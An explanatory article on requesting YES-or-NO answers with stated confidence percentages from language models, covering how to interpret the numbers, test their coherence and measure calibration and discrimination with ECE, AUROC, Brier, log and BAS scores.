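# Asking a language model for YES or NO with a confidence percentage: what the number means and how to combine repeated answers

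## What is asked of the model, and why a percentage is added

A language model is a program that takes in text and writes text in reply. People use such models to sort documents, grade answers and check facts, and much of this work consists of questions with two possible answers. Suppose an inspector has a pile of factory reports. The inspector puts one report into a prompt, the text a user sends to the model, and asks whether the report describes a safety incident. The prompt also asks for a YES or NO answer with a percentage for how sure the model is. The model replies "YES, 85%".

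People ordinarily read "YES, 85%" as meaning that YES has an 85% chance of being the right answer. Researchers call the percentage that the model writes next to its answer verbalized confidence, though *stated confidence* is a plainer name. It takes almost no extra computation to get, and it makes several things possible that a bare YES does not. It is also just text, which the model produces in the same way as the YES.

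### How a model arrives at an answer

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Suppose that where the answer belongs, YES has a probability of 0.72, NO has 0.24, and other openings such as "Probably" share the remaining 0.04. Out of 100 replies to the same prompt, about 72 will start with YES and about 24 with NO, but a user who asks once sees only one reply.

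The same spread is easier to see with open questions. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives five example answers to the question of who was the third president of the United States: James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Jefferson again and George Washington. Many services offer a setting called temperature that controls how random the draw is. Near zero, the most probable token is almost always chosen. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the setting has no effect on Claude Sonnet 5, so its users cannot turn the randomness down.

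After writing YES, the model computes probabilities for the next tokens and samples "85" from them. Nothing in this procedure ties the 85 to the 0.72 probability that YES had before it was sampled. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, chance enters through the reasoning. Two attempts may follow different lines of argument and end in different answers, each with a probability close to 1 by the time the model writes it.

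### Three ways to get a confidence figure

Asking the model for a number is the easiest way to get a confidence estimate. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), it requires access only to the model's text and at most one call. The user can request the answer and the number together, as Hsiao (2026) did in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, asking for a True-or-False verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100. The user can also ask in two steps. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of text labelling, one prompt shows the model a political advertisement again with the label the model already gave it, and asks for a single number between 0 and 1 for how likely that label is.

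Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). If each of 1,000 reports takes 2,000 tokens and each reply takes 500, including reasoning, the job costs $16 for input and $20 for output. A percentage adds perhaps five tokens to each reply, or 20 cents in all. The two-step version adds at least another $16 because the model reads every report twice. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* found that the percentage's reliability depends strongly on how the user asks for it.

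Instead of asking for a written number, a user can read the *token probability*, which is the probability the model's output layer assigns to a word such as YES. This is usually divided by the total for the two permitted answers, which with the values above gives 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.24) = 0.75. *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (2024) uses this calculation for labels of how well a document matches a search query. It takes one call and no extra text. However, the service has to return the probabilities, and the leading companies have become less willing to provide them. In Hsiao's list, Claude models have never returned them. Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro in November 2025. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned the 20 most probable tokens at each step, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return five, and only in some configurations. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) records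 that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen document the option, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can read the probabilities directly.

If a service returns only a short list of top tokens, that is generally enough for a YES-or-NO question. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) recomputed its results from the top 20 tokens alone, and they hardly changed, because the two verdict words are nearly always at the top of the list. Extreme probabilities are more of a problem. When three open-weight models in the same paper gave verdicts on mathematics problems, the probability of YES was within 0.02 of 0 or 1 in 68% to 96% of cases, depending on the model and the problem set. These probabilities can still be ranked, but few of them indicate doubt.

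The standard advice was to prefer token probabilities when they were available. Hsiao argues that this advice is out of date. In Hsiao's test, four GPT models graded summaries on criteria ranging from factual consistency to relevance, on which human experts agree much less. As the criteria became more subjective, the token method held up better on the two older models, but stated confidence held up better on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. This is thin evidence for a general rule because all four models came from one company, and the token method used a rating scale rather than YES and NO. A wider test would need token probabilities that Anthropic and Google either no longer supply or never did.

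The remaining way is to repeat the question and count the answers. Each time the model answers the same item is a *run*, and the *agreement rate* is the share of runs that give the same answer, so eight YES replies out of ten make 80%. This method needs only the text of the replies, but ten runs cost ten times as much as one, or about $360 for the 1,000 reports. Reasoning models don't lower that cost, since each run in the set-up of *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) is a complete execution with its own reasoning.

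When a model answers immediately, asking it the same question repeatedly is a way to estimate its hidden token probability. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) did this with ten samples per question because the probabilities were unavailable for many commercial models. The estimate is rough. If the true value is 0.75, the standard error over ten runs is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 10), or about 0.14. Agreement between runs also does little to distinguish items. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2024), GPT-4 labelled each text at least five times, and roughly 85% of the labels were the same every time. Those labels all share the top score, so the score can't be used to decide which of them to check first. A wrong answer also gets the top score if the model repeats it on every run.

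### Where the practice comes from

Written confidence and its main alternative both date from papers published in 2022. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow each answer to an arithmetic question with a confidence such as "61%" or "Medium". The training set held about 10,000 additions and subtractions with GPT-3's own answers, right or wrong. The target confidence was the share of questions of that type that GPT-3 got right. They then tested the model on other kinds of question, using mean squared error, where lower is better. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, the written confidence had an error of 0.22, against 0.37 for the token probability of the answer. On multiplication and division, the token probability did better, with an error of 0.10 against 0.16 for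 the written confidence.

They wanted the confidence stated in words because a claim can be phrased in many ways. Each phrasing gets only part of the token probability, so a low figure may reflect the number of phrasings more than doubt about the claim. This argument is much weaker for YES and NO, since there is hardly more than one way to write YES. Asking for a percentage still has the practical advantage that any model that writes text can write a number.

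Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, used token probabilities to measure confidence. They showed a model a question with a proposed answer, often one the model had written itself, and asked whether the answer was true or false. They called the probability the model gave to the option for "True" P(True). When their largest model gave one of its own answers a P(True) above one half, that answer was far more likely to be right than its answers in general. They also tried training models to write down, in steps from 0% to 100%, how confident they were of being able to answer a question, but set this aside after early experiments brought no major gains. A year later, Tian and colleagues asked ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude to state their confidence as a number, without special training. The stated confidences typically matched actual accuracy better than agreement over ten samples did.

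### What the number is for

A bare YES doesn't show whether the case was clear, such as an explosion, or doubtful, such as a loose handrail that was quickly fixed. Knowing the model's overall accuracy does not help much, because a model that is right 90% of the time may be right nearly always on explosions and little better than chance on loose handrails. *Clustering Zero-Shot Uncertainty Estimations* (Franck, Vennos and colleagues, 2025), a paper on yes-or-no questions, makes this argument for commercial models, where the user often sees only the reply.

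With a percentage, the inspector can sort the reports by confidence and read the least certain first. If missing an incident is far worse than wasting a quarter of an hour, the inspector can also move the threshold and open a report marked NO at 60%. When repeated runs disagree, a YES at 95% can be given more weight than a NO at 55%. Sending the least certain items to a person is the most established of these uses. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes it as the dominant way to combine human and model labelling, and cites cost reductions of 50% to 96% from work published in 2021.

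Checking the answers with the lowest stated confidence can catch more errors than checking at random. Suppose a model labels 1,000 reports and gets 900 right, and a person has time to check 200 of them and corrects every error there. A random 200 will contain about 20 of the 100 errors, so accuracy rises from 90% to about 92%. If the person instead checks the 200 reports with the lowest stated confidence, and these contain 60 errors, accuracy rises to 96%. Finding 60 errors by random checking would mean reading about 600 reports.

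The figure of 60 errors is an assumption, and the whole gain depends on it. If the percentages were unrelated to the errors, the 200 least confident reports would contain about 20 errors, like any other 200. If the percentages ranked the reports perfectly, those 200 would contain all 100 errors. The example also assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. *Double Triangle Annotation* cites evidence that people who see a model's label tend to defer to it, which is a good reason to hide the label from the checker.

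Only the order of the percentages matters here. If the model wrote 99% wherever 80% would have been accurate, and 98% wherever 60% would have been, the inspector would still check the same reports. The inspector needs discrimination, the ability of the number to separate right answers from wrong ones. Calibration, the match between the percentages and the share of answers that are right, makes no difference to this task. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, object to a widely used research measure because it depends only on the ranking, so a system isn't penalized when all its percentages are too high.

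Other uses need true probabilities. After the check, the inspector may want to estimate how many errors remain among the 800 reports that nobody read, which is actually 40. If the stated confidence on those reports averages 95%, the estimate is 800 × 0.05 = 40, which is correct. If the model wrote 99% for every report, the estimate is 8, and the inspector signs off a file with five times as many errors as expected. Thresholds based on how serious each kind of error is, and weighted votes, also go wrong when the stated confidence doesn't match the true probability.

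Totals of this kind can be estimated without trusting the percentages. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o label texts and then state the probability that each label was right. They used texts that people had already labelled to train a small statistical model to predict the error at each level of stated confidence. The larger the expected error, the greater the chance that they sent a text to a person, and they weighted each human correction by the inverse of that chance. If a text had a one in ten chance of going to a person, and the person changed NO to YES, the estimated total rose by ten to account for similar texts that nobody read. In large samples, this weighting makes the estimate right on average even when the model's labels and percentages are poor.

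In tests on five estimates about politeness, attitudes to global warming and political bias, the method needed at least 25% fewer human labels than human labelling alone to reach the same precision. Taking GPT-4o's labels at face value worked badly. In the test on global-warming headlines, the 90% confidence intervals from the model's labels never contained the value from the full set of human labels, and the estimated effect was in the wrong direction.

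## What the percentage refers to

Suppose the model answers the inspector's next report with "NO, 30%". The 30% is usually read as the chance that NO is right, which gives YES a 70% chance. But the model may have written the chance of YES, that the report describes an incident, and answered NO because 30% is less than half. The 30% could also be the amount of doubt about the NO, which again gives YES a 30% chance. The report should be one of the first the inspector opens if the chance of YES is 70%, but it can probably wait if the chance is 30%.

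To compare replies, it helps to convert them all to *P(YES)*, the probability that the true answer is YES. If the stated confidence is c, P(YES) is c after a YES and 1 minus c after a NO. "YES, 85%" becomes 85%, and "NO, 85%" becomes 15%. This conversion works only if the percentage refers to the answer next to it. With other meanings, the same replies give other results:

| Meaning of the percentage | P(YES) after "NO, 30%" | P(YES) after "YES, 30%" |
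|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer given is right | 70% | 30% |
| Chance that the true answer is YES | 30% | 30% |
| Chance that the answer given is wrong | 30% | 70% |

You can usually tell which meaning applies from a few hundred replies, but not from one. If the percentages are chances of being right, nearly all of them will be above 50%. If they are chances of YES, they will be high next to YES and low next to NO. If they are chances of error, nearly all will be below 50% for both answers.

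### Asking for uncertainty

When a prompt asks for "percentage uncertainty" instead of confidence, "YES, 20%" may mean a 20% chance of error, so P(YES) is 80%. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, where they train a model to write the probability that its answer is incorrect. In everyday speech, however, being 100% uncertain means having no idea, which is a 50% chance of error on a two-choice question. On that scale, 20% uncertainty is a 10% chance of error, and P(YES) is 90%. If the model writes its confidence despite the prompt, P(YES) is 20%.

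Before training, the small model in that study wrote uncertainties that were almost unrelated to its errors. When a wrong answer and a right answer were picked at random, the wrong one had the higher uncertainty about 52% of the time, and chance would be 50%. Training raised this to 82%. The study did not test a prompt that asked for confidence, so the word "uncertainty" may not be the cause. Still, asking for the chance that the answer is right avoids that possible problem and takes no extra effort.

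### Two formats from psychology

Psychologists use two main formats to ask people for probabilities on two-choice questions. Ariely, Au and colleagues, who studied averaging several people's estimates, call them choice half-scale and no-choice full-scale. On the half-scale, a person picks an answer and then rates it from 50% to 100%. On the full scale, the person gives only a probability, from 0% to 100%, that a statement is true. A person who thinks an incident has a 30% chance would write "NO, 70%" on the half-scale and "30%" on the full scale. Both convert to a P(YES) of 30%.

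Prompts for language models often mix the two scales. They ask the model to choose an answer, as on the half-scale, but allow any number from 0 to 100, as on the full scale. A reply such as "NO, 30%" is possible only because of this mixture. Hsiao's True-or-False prompt also mixes the scales this way.

The format can also affect how accurate the numbers are. Ronis and Yates (1987), in *Components of probability judgment accuracy*, had people judge basketball games and general-knowledge statements using three methods. The method that gave people an irrelevant cue made them more overconfident and their probabilities less accurate.

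### Confidence below 50%

If exactly one of YES and NO is right, their chances must add up to 100%. Taken literally, an answer of NO with 30% confidence contradicts itself, because it implies a 70% chance that YES is right, in which case the model should have answered YES.

A confidence below 50% can be reasonable for several reasons. With four possible answers, the best one may well have only a 35% chance of being correct. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used four-option questions, so its scale ran from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Its prompt also showed the model an answer it had given earlier, so a low rating could mean that the model would now answer differently. If a prompt says to answer YES whenever an incident is possible, "YES, 20%" is a sensible reply because the answer no longer depends on which option is more likely. Random sampling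 can also produce a low number. In the earlier example, about a quarter of replies start with NO even though YES is more probable. If the model then writes 25%, that number may be reasonable even though sampling picked the less likely answer.

The pattern across all the replies gives a first indication of what the percentage means. If 400 of 1,000 NO answers have percentages below 50%, the model is probably writing P(YES) or the chance of error. If only five do, they are more likely to be mistakes or unlucky samples. Items with known answers give a better test. If 40 such items received the reply "NO, 30%" and about 28 of them are really YES, the percentage was the chance that NO was right. If about 12 are really YES, it was P(YES) or the chance of error.

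Without known answers, the user can ask again with a clearer prompt or send these items to a person. Deleting the replies is a bad idea because it may remove some of the most doubtful items. Raising every number below 50% to 50% is not much better, because it discards any information those numbers contained about the items.

### When 50% means "no idea"

People sometimes write 50 without meaning a probability. Surveys about unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, had found suspiciously many answers of exactly 50. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced the excess to open-ended scales, on which some people use "fifty-fifty" to say that they have no idea. The excess disappeared when the scale listed explicit response options. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, found in an experiment with 1,202 people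 that the problem was smaller when probabilities were given as numbers rather than words.

When one answer to a YES-or-NO question is much more common than the other, a model that can't tell which is right should base its percentage on how common each answer is, not write 50%. Suppose 5% of the inspector's reports describe an incident, and 20 reports are too smudged to read. If smudging has nothing to do with incidents, each has about a 5% chance of describing one, and together they should contain about one incident. If the model writes 50% for each, they add ten to the estimated total instead of one. Studies have found that people sometimes say 50% when they have no idea, and a model that learned from human writing could easily do the same.

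### What the doubt is about

Even when it is clear which answer a percentage belongs to, the doubt can come from different places.

Some of the uncertainty behind the percentage is due to chance. If the question is whether a fair coin will land heads, 50% is the best possible answer, and further research won't improve it. *From Calibration to Collaboration* (2025) argues that the benchmarks commonly used for model uncertainty leave out this kind, so good results on them may be weak evidence of how well a model handles forecasts.

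An obscure fact, such as whether the mayor of a small town in 1911 owned a bakery, is already settled, perhaps in a local archive. A model whose training data lacked the record may reasonably give 50%, while the archivist would give 0% or 100%. Looking the fact up or asking a better-informed model is therefore worthwhile. People also seem to handle the two kinds of question differently. Participants in Ronis and Yates's experiment were right more often about general knowledge than about basketball games, but they were also more overconfident about general knowledge.

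When the criterion is vague, looking things up doesn't help. For example, someone who knows a post about export controls on AI chips thoroughly may still be unsure how to answer "Is this post about AI safety?", because the answer depends on what the person asking counts as AI safety. A 60% here is partly a guess about what that person meant, and defining the criterion in the prompt would remove much of the doubt.

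A model may also be predicting how people will disagree. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) uses sentence pairs that 100 people labelled. In one pair, the first sentence says that routine screening will require emergency clinicians to feel responsible for addressing substance abuse. The second says that routine screening has no impact on substance abuse prevention. Sixty people said the second contradicted the first, 37 said it might or might not be true, and three said it followed.

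The right confidence depends on who decides the correct answer. Suppose 60% of people would say that two sentences contradict each other, and the model answers YES. If one person chosen at random decides the correct answer, the model's confidence should be 60%. If the majority of three people decides, it should be 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. With a panel of 101, it should be about 98%. A model can therefore look badly underconfident just because it predicted individual labellers' answers and the user scored it against a majority.

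Finally, the percentage may measure the extent of something rather than confidence in the answer. If six of a text's ten paragraphs are about a subject, "YES, 60%" could mean that 60% of the text is about it. But if the rule for YES is "more than half", the confidence in YES should be close to 100%. In the inspector's case, a low percentage for a minor incident might likewise refer to how serious it was.

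### Testing whether the numbers behave like probabilities

There is a well-known argument that percentages can't be probabilities unless they obey the rules of probability. Suppose a model gives 70% to "this report describes an incident" and, in a separate prompt, 45% to "this report does not describe an incident". If each percentage is the price in cents of a ticket that pays $1 when its statement is true, someone who buys both tickets pays $1.15 and gets back $1, losing 15 cents whether or not the report describes an incident. If the percentages added up to less than 100%, the seller would be sure to lose instead.

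Philosophers and economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of stated probabilities fits some probability distribution if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it. Percentages that fit a distribution are called *coherent*.

Incoherence causes trouble even though the inspector isn't betting. If the model's answers over 1,000 reports average 20% for "describes an incident" and 88% for "does not describe an incident", the first wording gives an estimate of 200 incidents and the second gives 120.

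In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured incoherence by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against a model's stated probabilities. They asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 related events concerning a stock's next-day return, asking each question in a separate session. The guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from about 0.2 cents against GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, though the models differed far less in accuracy than in coherence.

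When GPT-OSS-120B got all 14 questions in one prompt, the incoherence almost vanished. However, *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) points out that a model that gets the options together can make the numbers add up by simple arithmetic. A test of coherence therefore needs separate prompts.

#### A question and its negation

The P(YES) values for a question and its negation should add up to 100%. Li and colleagues tested this on 480 pairs of questions, such as "Is it true that the label is neutral?" and the same question with "not neutral". For Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, the sum of the two stated probabilities differed from 100% by an average of 12 percentage points. The model favoured YES for both questions in 47 pairs and NO for both in 10.

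Most pairs added up to about 100%, but a minority missed by a lot. The model nearly always answered with one of a few numbers, and 70% of its answers were either 95% or 5%. A 95% paired with a 5% adds up to exactly 100%, while two 95% answers miss by 90 points. If all 57 contradictory pairs missed by that much, they alone would account for almost 11 of the 12 points in the average miss.

Token probabilities, read from the model's output layer, did worse in this test. They missed 100% by 29 points on average, and in 196 pairs they favoured NO for both questions. The same model's written probabilities leaned towards YES for both. Li and colleagues ran the model without written reasoning. Other models may do much better, and they cite an experiment in which GPT-5 passed this kind of test almost perfectly.

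#### A claim and a weaker claim

If every injury at work counts as a safety incident, the chance that a report describes an incident can't be lower than the chance that it describes an injury at work. A model that gives the injury 60% and the incident 50% breaks this rule. Li and colleagues tested Qwen's token probabilities against a version of this rule and found violations of more than five points in 14.5% of checks.

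*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, applies the same rule in a set of tests called CoherenceBench. It compares two-step questions, such as naming the birthplace of a film's director, with easier versions that supply the result of the first step, here the director's name. Anyone who gets the full question right should also get the easier one right, so confidence in the easier one should be at least as high, but it was lower in 31% of cases.

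Matta and colleagues got that figure by running each question 16 times on a Qwen reasoning model and using the agreement rate, rather than the model's stated confidence, as its confidence. Stated confidence broke the rule in only 4.9% of cases, which they attribute to it being close to 100% nearly everywhere. A model that writes 100% for both questions can't break the rule. In another test, when the model gave several different answers to the same factual question over 16 runs, its stated confidences in those answers should have added up to 100%, but the total was off by about 500 percentage points on average.

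The 31% may also be partly noise. An agreement rate from 16 runs is a rough estimate, so if the true rate were the same for both questions, the harder one would often show the higher rate by chance. Matta and colleagues argue that noise is not the explanation, because another inconsistency, between paraphrases of a question, grew when they used more runs. They don't report this check for the 31%.

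#### Newer models and a harder test

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven recent models follow the law of total probability. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a report's author is careful. If the author is careful, the chance of an incident is 90%, and if not, it is 40%. The overall chance of an incident must then be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 80%. Potash asked for each number in a separate call and compared the model's direct answer for the overall chance with the one calculated from the other three.

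For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two differed by less than two percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that remained when Potash reworded the questions. So language models no longer generally fail such tests, though users of smaller or cheaper models have more reason to check.

Within every model, the direct answers tended to be less accurate where the gap was larger. This is partly inevitable, since two different estimates of the same probability can't both be right. For the same reason, the test can flag doubtful answers even when nobody knows the truth. At the prices given earlier, asking the negated question for 100 reports would cost about $3.60.

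### Why an incoherent number can still be useful

An inspector who uses the percentages only to sort reports for checking just needs the order to be right. For example, the model might give three reports 95%, 90% and 70%, and give the negated questions 30%, 40% and 50%. Each pair adds up to more than 100%, but this doesn't affect the sorting if the order is right.

The CoherenceBench results support this reply. Agreement rate broke the weaker-claim rule 31% of the time, yet it separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other measure. A randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 83% of the time on agreement rate, but only 56% of the time on stated confidence, counting ties as half. The reply is logically sound, but a particular model still has to be tested to see whether its percentages rank answers well.

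Stated probabilities also tend to move in the right direction when the evidence changes. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) asked models how likely a statement was, then asked again in a separate call that added a sentence making it more or less likely. The average shift was in the right direction in all 15 set-ups and ranged from 16 to 29 points. The data record only which direction was correct, so we can't tell whether the shifts were the right size.

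Coherence isn't enough to make a number useful, either. A model that writes 50% for every question and 50% for its negation passes the test, but the inspector learns nothing from its answers.

### A prompt that removes the ambiguity

A good prompt defines the criterion, says whose judgement counts as right, and ties the percentage to the answer the model has chosen. It should also exclude degree and severity. Describing the percentage as a frequency may help too. In *Effects of a relative-frequency elicitation question on likelihood judgment accuracy*, college students judged their answers to two-choice questions. Some gave a probability, while others said how many of 100 equally certain answers would be right. The second group gave lower numbers and claimed complete certainty less often. For the inspector, the prompt could read:

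> A safety incident is an event at the site that injured someone, damaged equipment, or could easily have done either. Does this report describe a safety incident? Answer YES or NO, whichever is more likely to match the decision of a trained inspector who applies this definition to the full report. Then write the probability that your answer matches the inspector's decision, from 50% to 100%. Write 50% only if YES and NO are equally likely. About 80 out of 100 answers that you mark 80% should match. Do not use the percentage to rate how serious the event was or how much of the report is about it.

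With this wording, "NO, 70%" means P(YES) is 30%, and any reply with a confidence below 50% is an error that software can catch and send back.

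## How to measure whether stated percentages are accurate

To find out whether a stated "85%" can be trusted, the inspector must compare the model's answers with the correct ones on a sample of reports that a trained person has already labelled. For each report, the inspector records the percentage the model gave and whether its answer was right. The common measures need only these two values.

Developers rarely publish calibration figures. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures.

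### Calibration and overconfidence

If a model is calibrated, its answers at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Suppose the inspector tests ten labelled reports, and the model writes 95% five times and 55% five times:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 4 | 80% | +15 points |
| 55% | 5 | 3 | 60% | −5 points |
| Mean: 75% | 10 | 7 | 70% | +5 points |

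Overconfidence is the mean stated confidence minus the accuracy, which is 5 percentage points here. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in this figure. The expected calibration error, or ECE, avoids that by ignoring the sign of each gap:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

N is the number of answers, and nₖ is the number in group k. For the ten answers, the result is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 5 = 10 percentage points, which papers usually write as 0.10.

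If a model uses many different percentages, researchers sort them into ranges called bins, often ten of equal width. The choice of bins can change the result. With a single bin from 50% to 100%, the two gaps would cancel again and the ECE would fall to 5 points. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with 842 questions. With 15 bins, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037, clearly better than the 0.050 of a probe that reads the model's internal activity. With ten bins, they were almost tied, at 0.033 and 0.034.

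Chance also raises ECE in small samples, because a gap in either direction counts as error. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 answers at 80%, the share that is correct will differ from 80% by about 7 points on average. With 500 answers, the average difference is about 1.4 points. The 15-point gap in the table is weak evidence of miscalibration, since a model that is right 95% of the time will get at least one of five answers wrong about 23% of the time.

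### Discrimination

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC. Pair every right answer with every wrong answer, and AUROC is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half.

Seven of the ten answers are right and three are wrong, which makes 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in eight pairs, the wrong answer has the higher confidence in three, and the two tie in ten. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (8 + 5) / 21, or 0.62, a little better than the 0.5 that guessing would give.

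A model can have a perfect ECE even if its percentages don't show which answers are more likely to be wrong. Suppose it writes 80% next to each of 100 answers, and 80 of them are right. Its ECE is 0. But its AUROC is 0.5, because the right and wrong answers all have the same percentage, so the inspector can't use the percentages to choose which reports to check.

Suppose another model writes 70% next to each of its 80 right answers and 60% next to each of its 20 wrong ones. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its ECE is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 60, or 36 points. The inspector would much prefer this model, because opening the 20 reports marked 60% would catch every error. The inspector could also learn from labelled examples that 70% means right and 60% means wrong. Labelled examples wouldn't help in the same way with the model that always writes 80%, because any correction would give all its answers the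 same new number.

Calibration error (ECE) can fall without the percentages getting better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC). Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained a small Qwen model on mathematics questions with a reward for accurate percentages. ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, because the model had mostly changed which of a few percentages it stated until they matched its average accuracy. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, found the same when rescaling the token probabilities of six models that decide whether to flag content as unsafe. Adjusting one constant per model cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing the order of the answers.

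### Why honesty gives the best Brier score

A model can get a low ECE by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence every time. The Brier score also rewards higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. It is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. In the ten-answer example, each right answer at 95% adds 0.0025 and the wrong one adds 0.9025. Each right answer at 55% adds 0.2025 and each wrong one adds 0.3025. The total is 2.125, so the Brier score is 0.2125.

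Suppose the true chance that an answer is right is q, and the model writes p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on what the model writes, and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q. So the model gets its best (lowest) expected score by writing the true chance. If q is 80%, the expected score is 0.16 for writing 80%, 0.1825 for writing 95%, and 0.20 for writing 100%.

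Measures with this property are called proper scoring rules, and some sensible-looking measures lack it. If the inspector used the plain difference between p and y instead of its square, an honest 80% would have an expected score of 0.32 and a false 100% would have a better one, 0.20. A model trained on that measure would learn to exaggerate. *ConfTuner* (2025) trains models with a version of the Brier score for this reason.

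The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, and it is possible to separate them again. When all answers in a group have the same stated confidence, it equals

miscalibration − resolution + a(1 − a)

where a is the overall accuracy. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and a, so it is larger when the percentages pick out groups that really differ. The ten answers give 0.0125 − 0.01 + 0.21. Writing 70% every time would have scored 0.21, slightly better than the model did. Its percentages contained some information, but miscalibration cost more than that information was worth.

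In the study of 842 questions, ECE and the Brier score ranked two methods in opposite order. Recalibrated stated confidence had about half the ECE of the agreement rate over ten runs, but the agreement rate had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The recalibrated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to 28%, the share of answers that were right.

### Measures that treat confident errors more severely

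A wrong answer adds 0.81 to the Brier total at 90% confidence and 0.98 at 99%. These penalties are close, but the difference in confidence matters a lot to an inspector who files everything above 95% unread, because only the 90% answer would be checked. The *log score*, which is also a proper scoring rule, penalizes the 99% error much more than the 90% one. For a stated confidence p, it is −ln(p) if the answer is right and −ln(1 − p) if it is wrong, so a wrong answer adds 2.3 at 90%, 4.6 at 99% and an infinite amount at 100%.

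In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) based their Behavioral Alignment Score on the decision whether to use an answer. A user with a threshold t uses an answer only if its stated confidence is at least t. A right answer that is used scores 1 point, a wrong one loses t / (1 − t) points, and an unused answer scores 0. At a threshold of 80%, the penalty for an error is 4 points, because a user who would only just accept an 80% chance of being right thinks one error cancels out four right answers. At 95%, the penalty is 19 points.

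BAS averages the points over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For a stated confidence c, this works out to c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, and higher is better:

| Stated confidence | Brier, if wrong | Log score, if wrong | BAS, if right | BAS, if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 1.61 | 0.80 | −0.81 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.90 | −1.40 |
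| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.99 | −3.62 |

BAS also rewards an honest percentage. If the true chance is q, the expected BAS is c + (1 − q) ln(1 − c), which is highest when c equals q. When q is 80%, writing 80% gives an expected BAS of 0.48. Writing 65% lowers it to 0.44, and writing 95% lowers it to 0.35. The Brier score penalizes these two mistakes equally.

In a test on short factual questions, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same ECE, 68 and 69 points. Llama's BAS was lower (−2.97, compared with −1.26 for Mistral) because more of its wrong answers had confidence close to 100%.

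*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) points out that one near-certain error can dominate the whole BAS. A wrong answer at 100% would make it minus infinity, so Wu and colleagues treat 100% as 99.99%, which gives that answer −8.2. A cap of 99.9999% would have given it −12.8. If a model often writes 100%, its BAS therefore depends partly on an arbitrary cap.

Averaging over users with different thresholds causes another problem for YES and NO answers. A sensible confidence is never below 50%, so users with thresholds below 50% accept every answer, and including them only adds noise to the comparison. Estienne and colleagues propose a measure that leaves out these thresholds and has a setting for how heavily confident errors count. An inspector who already has a threshold can simply count the errors among the answers above it.

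### When YES is rare

Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports describe an incident. The model finds 18 of them, and correctly answers NO to 97% of the other 980:

| | Truly YES | Truly NO | Share of answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers YES | 18 | 29 | 38% |
| Model answers NO | 2 | 951 | 99.8% |

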